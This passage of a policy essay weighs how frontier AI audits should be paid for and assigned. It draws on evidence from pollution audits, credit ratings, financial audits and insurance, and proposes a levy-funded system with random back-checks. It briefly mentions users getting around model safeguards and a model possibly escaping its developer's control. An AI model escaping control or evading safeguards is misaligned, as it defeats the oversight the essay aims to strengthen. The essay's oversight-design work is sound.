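Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees for its regular audits in January 2015, after the High Court approved them, but it did not adopt the on-site back-checks. As of 2019, officials were still reviewing the auditors' reports themselves, and 3ie suggests that a shortage of staff or money and the influence of existing auditors may explain why. India's national audit rules also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

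The trial therefore doesn't show that Gujarat's current system works, or that an AI audit system would work if the regulator assigned auditors by lottery but never repeated any of their tests.

### Competition among vehicle inspectors

Gujarat's plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, which should be easier when there are more auditors. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined this using 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 licensed stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete by charging less. But many also repaired cars, and drivers who failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year.

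Each additional rival station within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since 93 percent of cars already passed, about one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times this effect.

Bennett and colleagues adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage because stations with more rivals might have tested cleaner cars. They then looked at stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles. These stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby.

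A change in the testing rules provides stronger evidence. Mechanics could hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but this also reset several indicators that took many miles of driving to become ready again. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two indicators unready, but newer cars were allowed only one, which made cheating harder. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points among the older cars but had almost no effect among the newer ones.

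New stations responded to competition more strongly than established ones. The new stations had few regular customers, and 40 percent of them closed within a year. An AI auditor trying to win its first large client might face similar pressure.

New York carried out nearly 7,000 inspections of stations in 2010, some of them undercover, and revoked 66 licenses. Even so, competition apparently still influenced some stations.

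For AI, the number of auditors probably matters less than who chooses among them. If developers choose, licensing more firms gives them more chances to find a lenient one. A regulator that assigned the auditors could license many firms without creating this problem.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but since the early 1970s most of the money has come from the companies that issue the bonds. A better grade lets a company borrow more cheaply, so companies benefit from generous ratings.

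Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) studied this change in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Before S&P switched, it rated the same bonds lower on average than Moody's did. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. The rise lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points.

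S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, as one would expect if being paid by issuers made the agency more generous. Jiang and colleagues compared two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, so a general improvement in the economy can't easily explain the result.

However, the higher ratings may also have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. When they gave a company a more optimistic rating, the company tended to be more profitable later. The proposed explanation is that a contract with the issuer gave the agency better access to private information.

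The two findings are compatible. Suppose an agency that relies on public records gives two companies a B. Once the companies start paying for their ratings, the agency sees their private accounts. It upgrades the stronger company to an A but leaves the weaker one at B to avoid losing its business. The average rating has gone up, and the ratings now distinguish the two companies. But if the weaker company deserved a C, investors who buy its bonds are still taking more risk than they think.

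Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the effect of Fitch's growth into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch had a larger share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings tracked the interest rates investors demanded less closely.

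S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one calculation, companies with low ("speculative") grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with high ("investment") grades when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was large. Accurate ratings should produce a large difference between the two groups.

These figures are less conclusive than the Gujarat trial because Fitch did not choose its industries at random. But its growth in an industry was unrelated to that industry's profits or borrowing. Companies had not become harder to judge, since ordinary accounting data predicted defaults as well as before. Companies also could not avoid a strict rating, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every public corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid.

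Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable to rating agencies by reducing their future profits. An agency that expects large profits has a lot to lose if investors stop trusting it. Future income can encourage leniency, but it can also encourage honesty if it depends on the trust of many investors rather than on one client's next contract.

Having investors pay for ratings doesn't entirely remove the problem. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors favor the positions those investors already hold. This bias was smaller when the rated company's investors were more sophisticated. If insurers paid for AI audits, an insurer that had already covered a developer might not welcome bad news about it.

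### A certificate for breast implants

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed a certification firm's approval to sell its breast implants in the European Union, and it hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to assess the quality system behind them. PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland inspected the factory repeatedly, but it announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the unapproved material. French health inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

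A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it should have made surprise visits and checked PIP's purchase records, which would have shown that the company was not buying enough approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to do either, but had to act when they saw evidence that a device might break the rules. Germany's highest civil court then rejected the claim. But in 2021 a Paris appeals court held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence in a case brought by French and foreign patients.

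TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it, and a government inspector who announced every visit might have been fooled too. The case is therefore better evidence about weak inspections than about who pays the auditor, although a firm that wants to keep its client has little reason to make unannounced visits. The Paris ruling also came eleven years after the fraud was discovered, and auditors may give little weight to a penalty that far off when deciding how carefully to work.

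### Financial audits after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which let companies keep paying their auditors but changed much else about the arrangement.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, a choice managers used to make. Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the partner in charge must hand over to a colleague after five years. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the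 US financial regulator, also wanted companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it.

There is fairly good evidence that inspections improve audits. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms in their countries, even when those firms audited companies listed in the United States. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux, an accounting researcher, compared those firms with foreign firms that the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began.

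Partner rotation has less support. Using the board's own data, Gipper, Hail and Leuz found no general decline in audit quality as a partner stayed with a client, and little improvement when a new partner took over. Similarly, a three-year limit in Gujarat had not kept auditors honest. Rotation within a firm is also a weak remedy in theory, because the firm still wants to keep the client.

Inspectors still find many bad audits. In 39 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46 percent a year earlier, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the accounts or on the company's financial controls. The board picks many audits for inspection because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

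The board has also had trouble keeping its inspection plans secret. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from former board employees it had hired and one who still worked at the board. KPMG used the lists to improve its work on those audits. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on training exams. Gujarat's back-checks, by contrast, were useful partly because auditors did not know which readings the colleges would repeat.

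An inspection board can lose political support as well. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the final law did not include this change. The SEC removed the board's chair that summer and appointed a largely new board in early 2026. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. This body would need protection from both the AI companies and the audit firms.

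### Audits of platforms and hiring software

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The fee cannot depend on the result. An audit firm can audit the same company for at most ten years in a row, and cannot advise it on the audited matters in the year before or after the audit.

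Platforms published the first of these audits in late 2024. Several of the audits reported failures to comply, so auditors don't always give clean reports to the companies that pay them. It probably helps that the European Commission receives the reports and can investigate platforms itself. If an auditor hides a fault and the Commission finds it, the auditor may have to explain why the report left it out.

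The Commission investigates companies without waiting for their auditors. It opened a case against the social network X in December 2023, before the first audits were available. Two years later it fined X €120 million over misleading account verification, a poor advertising database, and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also made it too difficult for researchers to get data. These cases show that a regulator can keep enough expertise to investigate for itself while companies pay for routine audits, but they don't show how often auditors miss violations.

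New York City's Local Law 144 is a much weaker example. Since July 2023, employers that rely on certain automated hiring tools have needed a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30 percent of men and 15 percent of women, women have an "impact ratio" of 0.5. The employer must publish a summary, but the law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

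Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in early 2024 and found audit reports from only 18. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with an embarrassing audit could therefore decide that the law did not require one. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

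Local Law 144 failed mainly because few employers published an audit and the city rarely checked, so changing who pays the auditors would not have helped much.

### When does auditee-pays work?

Defenders of having companies pay their own auditors can argue that auditors need their reports to be credible. The ratings evidence supports this, as long as users can find out fairly soon whether a report was right. Becker and Milbourn contrast credit raters with stock analysts, for whom another study found that competition had good effects. Analysts make short-term predictions, and the investors who use their advice pay them indirectly. It may take ten or twenty years to find out whether a bond rating was right.

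Liability could also keep auditors careful if courts act quickly and the auditor has enough money to pay. In the PIP case, the courts acted slowly. The FRONTIER Act's protection from lawsuits would remove most of this pressure from IVOs.

A company may be more willing to show its secrets to an auditor it has chosen, and the 2014 ratings study gives this argument some support. The argument matters more for AI than for pollution, since an inspector can measure smoke without understanding the factory's business plans. But a law can require a company to give an auditor access without letting the company choose the auditor.

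Speed is the least tested argument. A developer about to release a model can hire a familiar firm at once, while a regulator might take weeks to assign a suitable one. None of these studies measured such delays. Gujarat took three years to put its reforms into practice, but it spent that time getting a court to approve the new system, not assigning auditors.

The evidence for letting companies choose and pay their auditors is strongest when errors come to light quickly and the auditor would then lose business from many people who trusted it. It is weakest when only the client would notice whether an audit was careful or careless.

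### What is different about frontier AI

Six companies signed the White House accord, compared with the 473 plants in Gujarat's trial. Random assignment could still stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor, but the auditor might hope to consult for that company later. Measuring auditors' accuracy would also be much harder. At the end of the trial, Duflo and colleagues could compare more than 1,100 pairs of readings by auditors and back-checkers. If six AI companies were each audited once a year, a regulator that repeated one in five audits would repeat only about one a year.

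It could instead repeat a fifth of the tests within every audit, which might provide hundreds of comparisons. It would need a saved copy of the exact model the auditor tested, because developers change their models often. It would also have to choose the tests itself and keep its choice secret, as the KPMG affair shows.

Cheating would also be harder to detect in AI audits that rely on judgment rather than measurement. Gujarat's limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic meter, and two competent laboratories could measure the same chimney and get roughly the same answer. The researchers could detect cheating partly because so many readings were just below the limit. An auditor who decides that an AI model's safeguards are "adequate" leaves no such pattern, and a back-checker who disagrees might simply hold a different honest opinion.

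*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine kinds of audit in fields such as aviation, finance and medical software. Public bodies tended to be more involved where risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. Frontier AI has all these features. However, the comparison describes what governments do and does not measure whether public audits work better than private ones.

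The most serious difference is that a catastrophe would rarely reveal a bad audit. Suppose a careful auditor approves only models with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while a careless one approves models with a 1 in 100 chance. If each audited six companies for ten years, the careful auditor would have a 94 percent chance of a clean record, and the careless one would still have a 55 percent chance. Customers and regulators who judged the auditors by their records usually couldn't tell them apart.

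A regulator could learn more from smaller failures. It could count how often users quickly found ways around safeguards that an auditor had called strong, and use those counts to compare auditors. But an auditor that predicted ordinary misuse well might still be poor at judging whether a model could escape its developer's control.

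## Which parts of AI assurance should governments keep, and who should pay for the rest?

A government can do some parts of an audit itself and leave others to private firms. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into three steps: developing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. Tax collection can also be divided. In some neighborhoods of Kananga, chiefs told state agents which households could pay, and the agents collected the tax. An AI regulator could likewise design a test, let a private firm run it, and judge the result.

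The table lists five arrangements, which a government could combine.

| Arrangement | Why the checker might be strict | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officials test models themselves | They lose no client by reporting a fault | Too few staff, or political pressure |
| A regulator assigns private auditors and pays them from a levy | The developer can't dismiss them | Auditors may hope for consulting work later |
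| Insurers choose the auditors and pay for losses | A missed fault costs the insurer money | Insurance covers only a small part of a catastrophe |
| The developer chooses a licensed auditor | Carelessness could cost the auditor its license | The developer can choose the most accommodating firm |
| A public body audits the auditors | It may expose a softened report | It learns little if it reads files and never repeats a test |

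### Which tests should officials run?

Stein and colleagues base their answer on nine kinds of audit, eight of them American. They first ask how critical an audit is, which depends on features such as the danger to outsiders and the cost of verifying a company's claims. For the most critical audits, they think independence matters more than cost, so a public body or auditors it appoints should do the work. They then ask who has the staff, skills and access to audit efficiently.

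In aviation, where failures can do great harm, US officials take part in all three steps. Radio devices are likely to do less harm, and there are too many products for officials to examine each one, so private firms collect and judge the evidence, and officials check the firms.

Which AI tests governments should keep depends largely on how much access to the model the tester needs. In a black-box test, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs, as a customer would. A white-box test examines the model's internal workings, and a gray-box test falls in between. The paper recommends that public bodies participate directly in white-box and gray-box tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security. The results of these tests could show an attacker how to misuse the model, and officials can get security clearances and a legal right of access.

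Private firms under public oversight could audit a company's governance and security, and run standard black-box tests. Auditing firms already do similar work in other industries. Governance audits mostly involve reading documents about how a company identifies risks and who is responsible for them.

This is a sensible division, but the depth of access a test needs is only a rough guide to how important that test is. An ordinary governance audit might reveal that managers overruled their safety team before a release, which could matter more than anything in the model's internal workings. A government that left all governance audits to firms chosen by developers would have little chance of learning of such a decision.

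Stein and colleagues also find that the division of work can change over time. In fields such as aviation and medicine, officials first learned from direct access to companies' information and wrote more standardized guidelines, and private auditors then gradually took over some of the work. Montesquieu recommended the opposite order for new taxes, with tax farmers inventing the methods and officials taking over later, and England's customs board did borrow methods from its tax farmers. But treasury officials could tell whether a collection method worked by how much money it brought in. Nobody yet knows which AI tests predict serious harm, and officials who had never run any would find it hard to judge the methods they inherited. For the most critical tests, it therefore seems safer for officials to do the work first and for private auditors to take over some of it later, as in aviation.

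### How many officials would that take?

Stein and colleagues counted the public employees who work on audits in each field. They then scaled the numbers to an industry with $25 billion in annual revenue, the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024.

| Field | Public staff | Scaled to the size of the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
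| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |

They conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI if its risks remain as uncertain as those of nuclear power or aviation. Most would have to be technical specialists, who make up more than 70 percent of the auditing teams at the Food and Drug Administration. Auditing for a single threat, such as AI help with biological weapons, might take up to a dozen people.

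The paper calls these figures a first, simplistic estimate, and the top row shows why. It scales an office of 40 people up to at least 1,250 because the industry that the office oversees is so small. The AI industry has grown since 2024, so repeating the calculation with today's revenue would give much larger numbers, even though there are still only a handful of frontier developers to audit. The estimate of a dozen auditors per threat is probably a better starting point for a budget, because it depends on the work to be done.

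### What Britain and the United States have now

Britain's AI Security Institute reports that it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing power. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If spread over three years, this would raise its annual budget by about 60 percent.

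The AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before their release and can compare models from competing companies. In a recent evaluation of how well leading models carry out cyberattacks, it found that the best models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months during most of 2025. A private auditor with one or two clients couldn't easily make this comparison, because it would need to run consistent tests on many companies' models for more than a year.

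However, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has no regulatory power and that its researchers don't learn how companies train their top models. The institute also keeps much of its research private. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluations, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Companies can presumably decline.

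The institute is also close to the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and it has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. People who have never worked at a frontier developer might not be able to do the job, just as John Law needed former tax farmers to run French tax collection. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give a British biosecurity program up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits are not for the institute's testing, but they could be worth three times the institute's £66 million budget. A government that came to depend on such gifts might hesitate to publish embarrassing findings about the donors.

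The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the federal standards agency, is in a much weaker position. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of the standards agency took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as "tiny" and reported that it still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House.

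The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece supporting the FRONTIER Act, says CAISI would decide how much risk is acceptable, together with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts. That is a lot to ask of CAISI as it stands. In June, a House committee advanced a separate bill by Representative Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal mandate would make the center harder to close, but it wouldn't by itself stop the White House from directing its staff.

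### Letting someone else choose the auditor

Neither government could do all the testing soon, so private auditors will probably do much of it. Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay them without letting the developer hire them directly. Insurers could pay, as could business customers in fields such as medicine. A regulator could run a common fund, or an industry body or independent organization could collect a levy from every developer. But they say there is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, and recommend more research instead of choosing one. The Gujarat trial is the best evidence for any of them, but it tested assigned auditors, fixed fees and back-checks together.

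If customers pay for audits, they may not fund enough testing. A hospital cares whether a model gives bad medical advice, but it has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Once one hospital buys an audit, others could also use the report without paying, so each has a reason to wait for another to buy it.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For leading companies, which spent between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, this came to roughly $10 million to $50 million each. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and an auditor would have to leave a company after a set period.

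No single company could then reward a lenient auditor. But the plan relies on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to bring in the first members and money. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked its report could leave. If six companies contributed equally, one departure would cut the fund's income by a sixth, so its managers might avoid assessors whom several companies disliked. A levy required by law would prevent companies from withdrawing their contributions.

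Fathom promotes independent verification organizations (IVOs) and wants verification of catastrophic risks to be mandatory. But its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than mandatory ones, and it leaves open whether there should be only one IVO. With a single IVO, developers couldn't shop for a lenient firm, but the government might be unable to replace a bad one, as French kings discovered with the General Farm. Public testers would help even if they did few audits, because the government could credibly threaten to dismiss a contractor whose work they could take over.

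A public body that audits the auditors could work alongside any of these arrangements. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and enough freedom to revise its methods quickly. Its inspectors would need access to the models, since an auditor's file can't show what harder tests would have found.

### Would insurers be stricter?

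*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers, proposes replacing auditors paid by developers with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a developer's risk loses its own money, so it would have reason to choose a careful auditor or do the checking itself.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) explains how insurers influence their customers. They can refuse to insure a company that doesn't meet a safety standard, charge less for safer practices, monitor the company during the contract, and deny a claim if it behaved recklessly. Trout works for an AI insurer but completed the underlying research before joining it. American workers' compensation laws of the 1910s made employers responsible for workplace injuries, and insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers. Injury rates fell by half between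 1926 and 1945, though better machinery presumably accounts for part of the decline.

An insurer, like a tax farmer, is a residual claimant. It collects a premium and keeps what is left after paying claims. It can keep more by preventing accidents or by avoiding payment when they happen. Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers have sometimes used lawyers to keep investigators' findings from the insurers' customers, because the findings might have been evidence of negligence. To prevent this, Trout wants companies to disclose more and developers to be liable for certain catastrophes without victims having to prove negligence.

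The main objection is that insurers can't yet price these risks. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), generative AI fails three of the nine standard conditions for insurability outright: nobody knows the largest possible loss, nobody knows how often losses will occur, and insurers can't see whether customers have the safeguards they describe. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. Specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI can reportedly buy only about $300 million of insurance.

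These limits matter because an insurer gains only from preventing losses it has agreed to pay. Suppose better tests cost $2 million a year and reduce the annual chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The tests would prevent an average of $50 million in losses a year, but an insurer whose limit is $50 million would save only $250,000 a year, and one whose limit is $300 million would save $1.5 million. Neither would pay for the tests, because an insurer's limit would have to exceed $400 million for its savings to exceed their cost.

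Trout replies that every new risk lacks historical data, and that testers can attack an AI model far more cheaply than they could stress-test a nuclear reactor. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident every 400 years of reactor operation, which was roughly right. A government report estimated one every 20,000 years. Trout adds that even crude premiums would discourage excessive risk by making companies pay more as they expand.

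The nuclear example is fairly strong evidence that insurers can sometimes judge a rare danger better than official experts. But a reactor changes little from year to year, whereas a developer may replace its best model within months. Nuclear insurers also work alongside public regulators, so the example doesn't show that insurance could replace public inspection.

For catastrophes, Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. If necessary, the government could force insurers to share the risk instead. The companies in a mutual would pay for one another's accidents, and a disaster at one could bring public anger on all of them, so each would want the others to be careful. However, six members could agree to tolerate a dangerous practice that they all found profitable. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, for which investors put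 up money in advance. Regulators could make a minimum amount a condition of a license, so that at least some money would be available to victims.

Trout (2024) proposed that the government charge developers a compulsory fee based on their risk and agree to cover the losses. The government could promise to cover far larger losses than private insurers could. But it would have to estimate the risk, so it would need many of the skills that private insurers were supposed to supply. As Trout points out, governments couldn't pay for an existential disaster either.

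CSIS recommends licensing IVOs partly because insurers need reliable information to set prices. Insurance might therefore be a useful supplement to good audits once they exist, but it doesn't seem ready to replace them. If insurers relied on reports from auditors the developers chose, they would also inherit the conflict of interest that AI Frontiers proposes removing.

### The case against public control

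*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) argues that governments know little about frontier models beyond what companies choose to tell them. A regulator can buy a car and take it apart, but it can't rebuild a frontier model in its own laboratory. The pay gap in Britain makes this harder to fix. A public agency that loses its best tester to an AI company may take months to replace them. Stein and colleagues also rate public bodies as less flexible than firms that developers hire directly.

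Governments also have their own interests. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on July 1. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly stated that it did not require licensing. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that these actions amount to licensing in practice. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

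A developer that doesn't know the standard can't easily challenge a decision or prove that a rival got better treatment. Officials could use a safety test to punish a company that had annoyed them or to help one they favored. Merchants in Rome had a similar problem before Nero published the rules of each tax, except that private collectors, rather than the state, kept the rules secret.

This is the best argument against giving CAISI a veto over new models while its staff report to the White House, but it is a weaker argument against public testing. The Commerce Department already had the power to stop Anthropic's models, and hiring private auditors wouldn't take that power away. Without their own testers, officials would use it with less evidence. A law could also separate the job of testing models from the job of restricting them. A testing institute whose director served a fixed term could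 publish its methods and report its findings, and another agency would have to give reasons for restricting a model and defend them in court.

Governments' lack of staff is a better reason to start small than to leave everything to private firms. Hadfield suggests registration as a first step. Developers would tell the government in confidence how much computing power and data they had used to train a model, what tests they had run, and what risks they knew about. They wouldn't have to meet any standard, but commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered. Officials would gradually learn the state of the technology by reading these disclosures.

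Early states did something similar when they mapped plots of land and recorded who owed tax on them, a comparison Hadfield draws from James Scott. But Hadfield also wants the government to be able to halt a model quickly by suspending its registration. That power would raise the same concerns as the June order unless the law limited when officials could use it.

Speed is easier to deal with. A regulator can assign auditors to each developer months before any release, so a developer with a finished model doesn't have to wait for a lottery and a contract. It would still have to wait for the tests, and a serious audit may require some delay.

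### A levy on six developers

One possible design combines a compulsory levy, assigned auditors, fixed fees and a public institute that repeats some of the tests. Suppose the law covers six developers and requires two audits of each per year. If each audit covers four threats, and a team of 12 works on each threat for two months, then one audit takes 96 person-months, or eight person-years.

The fundraising goal of AVERI, a non-profit that Brundage founded to promote AI auditing, gives a rough estimate of labor costs. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that AVERI wanted to raise $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, an audit costs $3.7 million. The fee in this example is $4 million, so an auditor can do the work properly and still make a small profit.

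| Part of the design | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Private audits | 12 audits at $4 million | $48 million |
| Back-checks | A fifth of all tests, or about 19 public staff | $9 million |
| Sensitive tests and new methods | 60 public staff | $28 million |
| Computing and secure facilities | A rough allowance | $15 million |
| Total | | $100 million |

The developers would pay in proportion to their capital spending on AI. If they spent an average of $50 billion each, raising the $100 million would take a levy of about 0.033 percent, less than the 0.05 percent that Koivula and Tlaie suggest. A company spending $3 billion a year would pay about $1 million, much less than the $8 million its two audits would cost, so the levy wouldn't drive out smaller competitors.

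The total could easily be higher. Britain's institute spends up to £660,000 (about $880,000) per member of technical staff, although that figure also covers other employees and some computing. If the public staff in this design cost that much each, the total would rise to about $130 million.

Staff may be harder to find than money. The design needs about 96 private auditors and 79 public employees, or 175 people in total. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating frontier AI safety at specialist non-profits and government institutes. If there are 300, the design would need more than half of them. A government would probably have to start with one audit a year, or cover fewer threats, while it trained more people.

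The institute would draw an auditor for each developer by lottery every six months. The developer couldn't dismiss the auditor, and a harsh report wouldn't change the auditor's chance of being drawn again. Auditors would have to agree not to consult for any of the six companies for two years.

The institute would repeat a fifth of the tests, using a saved copy of the model, and choose them only after the auditor had submitted its results. Suppose an audit has 200 tests and the auditor has falsified five. If the institute repeats 40 at random, it has a 68 percent chance of including at least one of the five. If the auditor has falsified only one, the chance is 20 percent. The institute could therefore prioritize the tests that matter most, and hold back $1 million of each fee until it had finished. It would also need to run some tests more than once, because a model can give different answers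 to the same question and an honest auditor shouldn't lose money over that.

### The danger that an honest audit misses

Under this design, an honest audit could still miss a serious danger. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. The auditor might run every test properly and the institute might get the same results, but both could miss the problem because neither knows how to look for it.

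Suppose the standard tests detect 60 percent of serious flaws. An honest auditor then misses 40 percent, and repeating the same tests finds almost none of those. If the institute used a different method that also detected 60 percent, and the two methods' misses were independent, only 16 percent of flaws would escape both. This is why, in the example, 60 public employees work on sensitive tests and new methods, and only 19 repeat the auditors' work. But testers who all learned their methods at the same few companies would tend to overlook the same flaws, so the share that escaped both would probably be between 16 and 40 percent.
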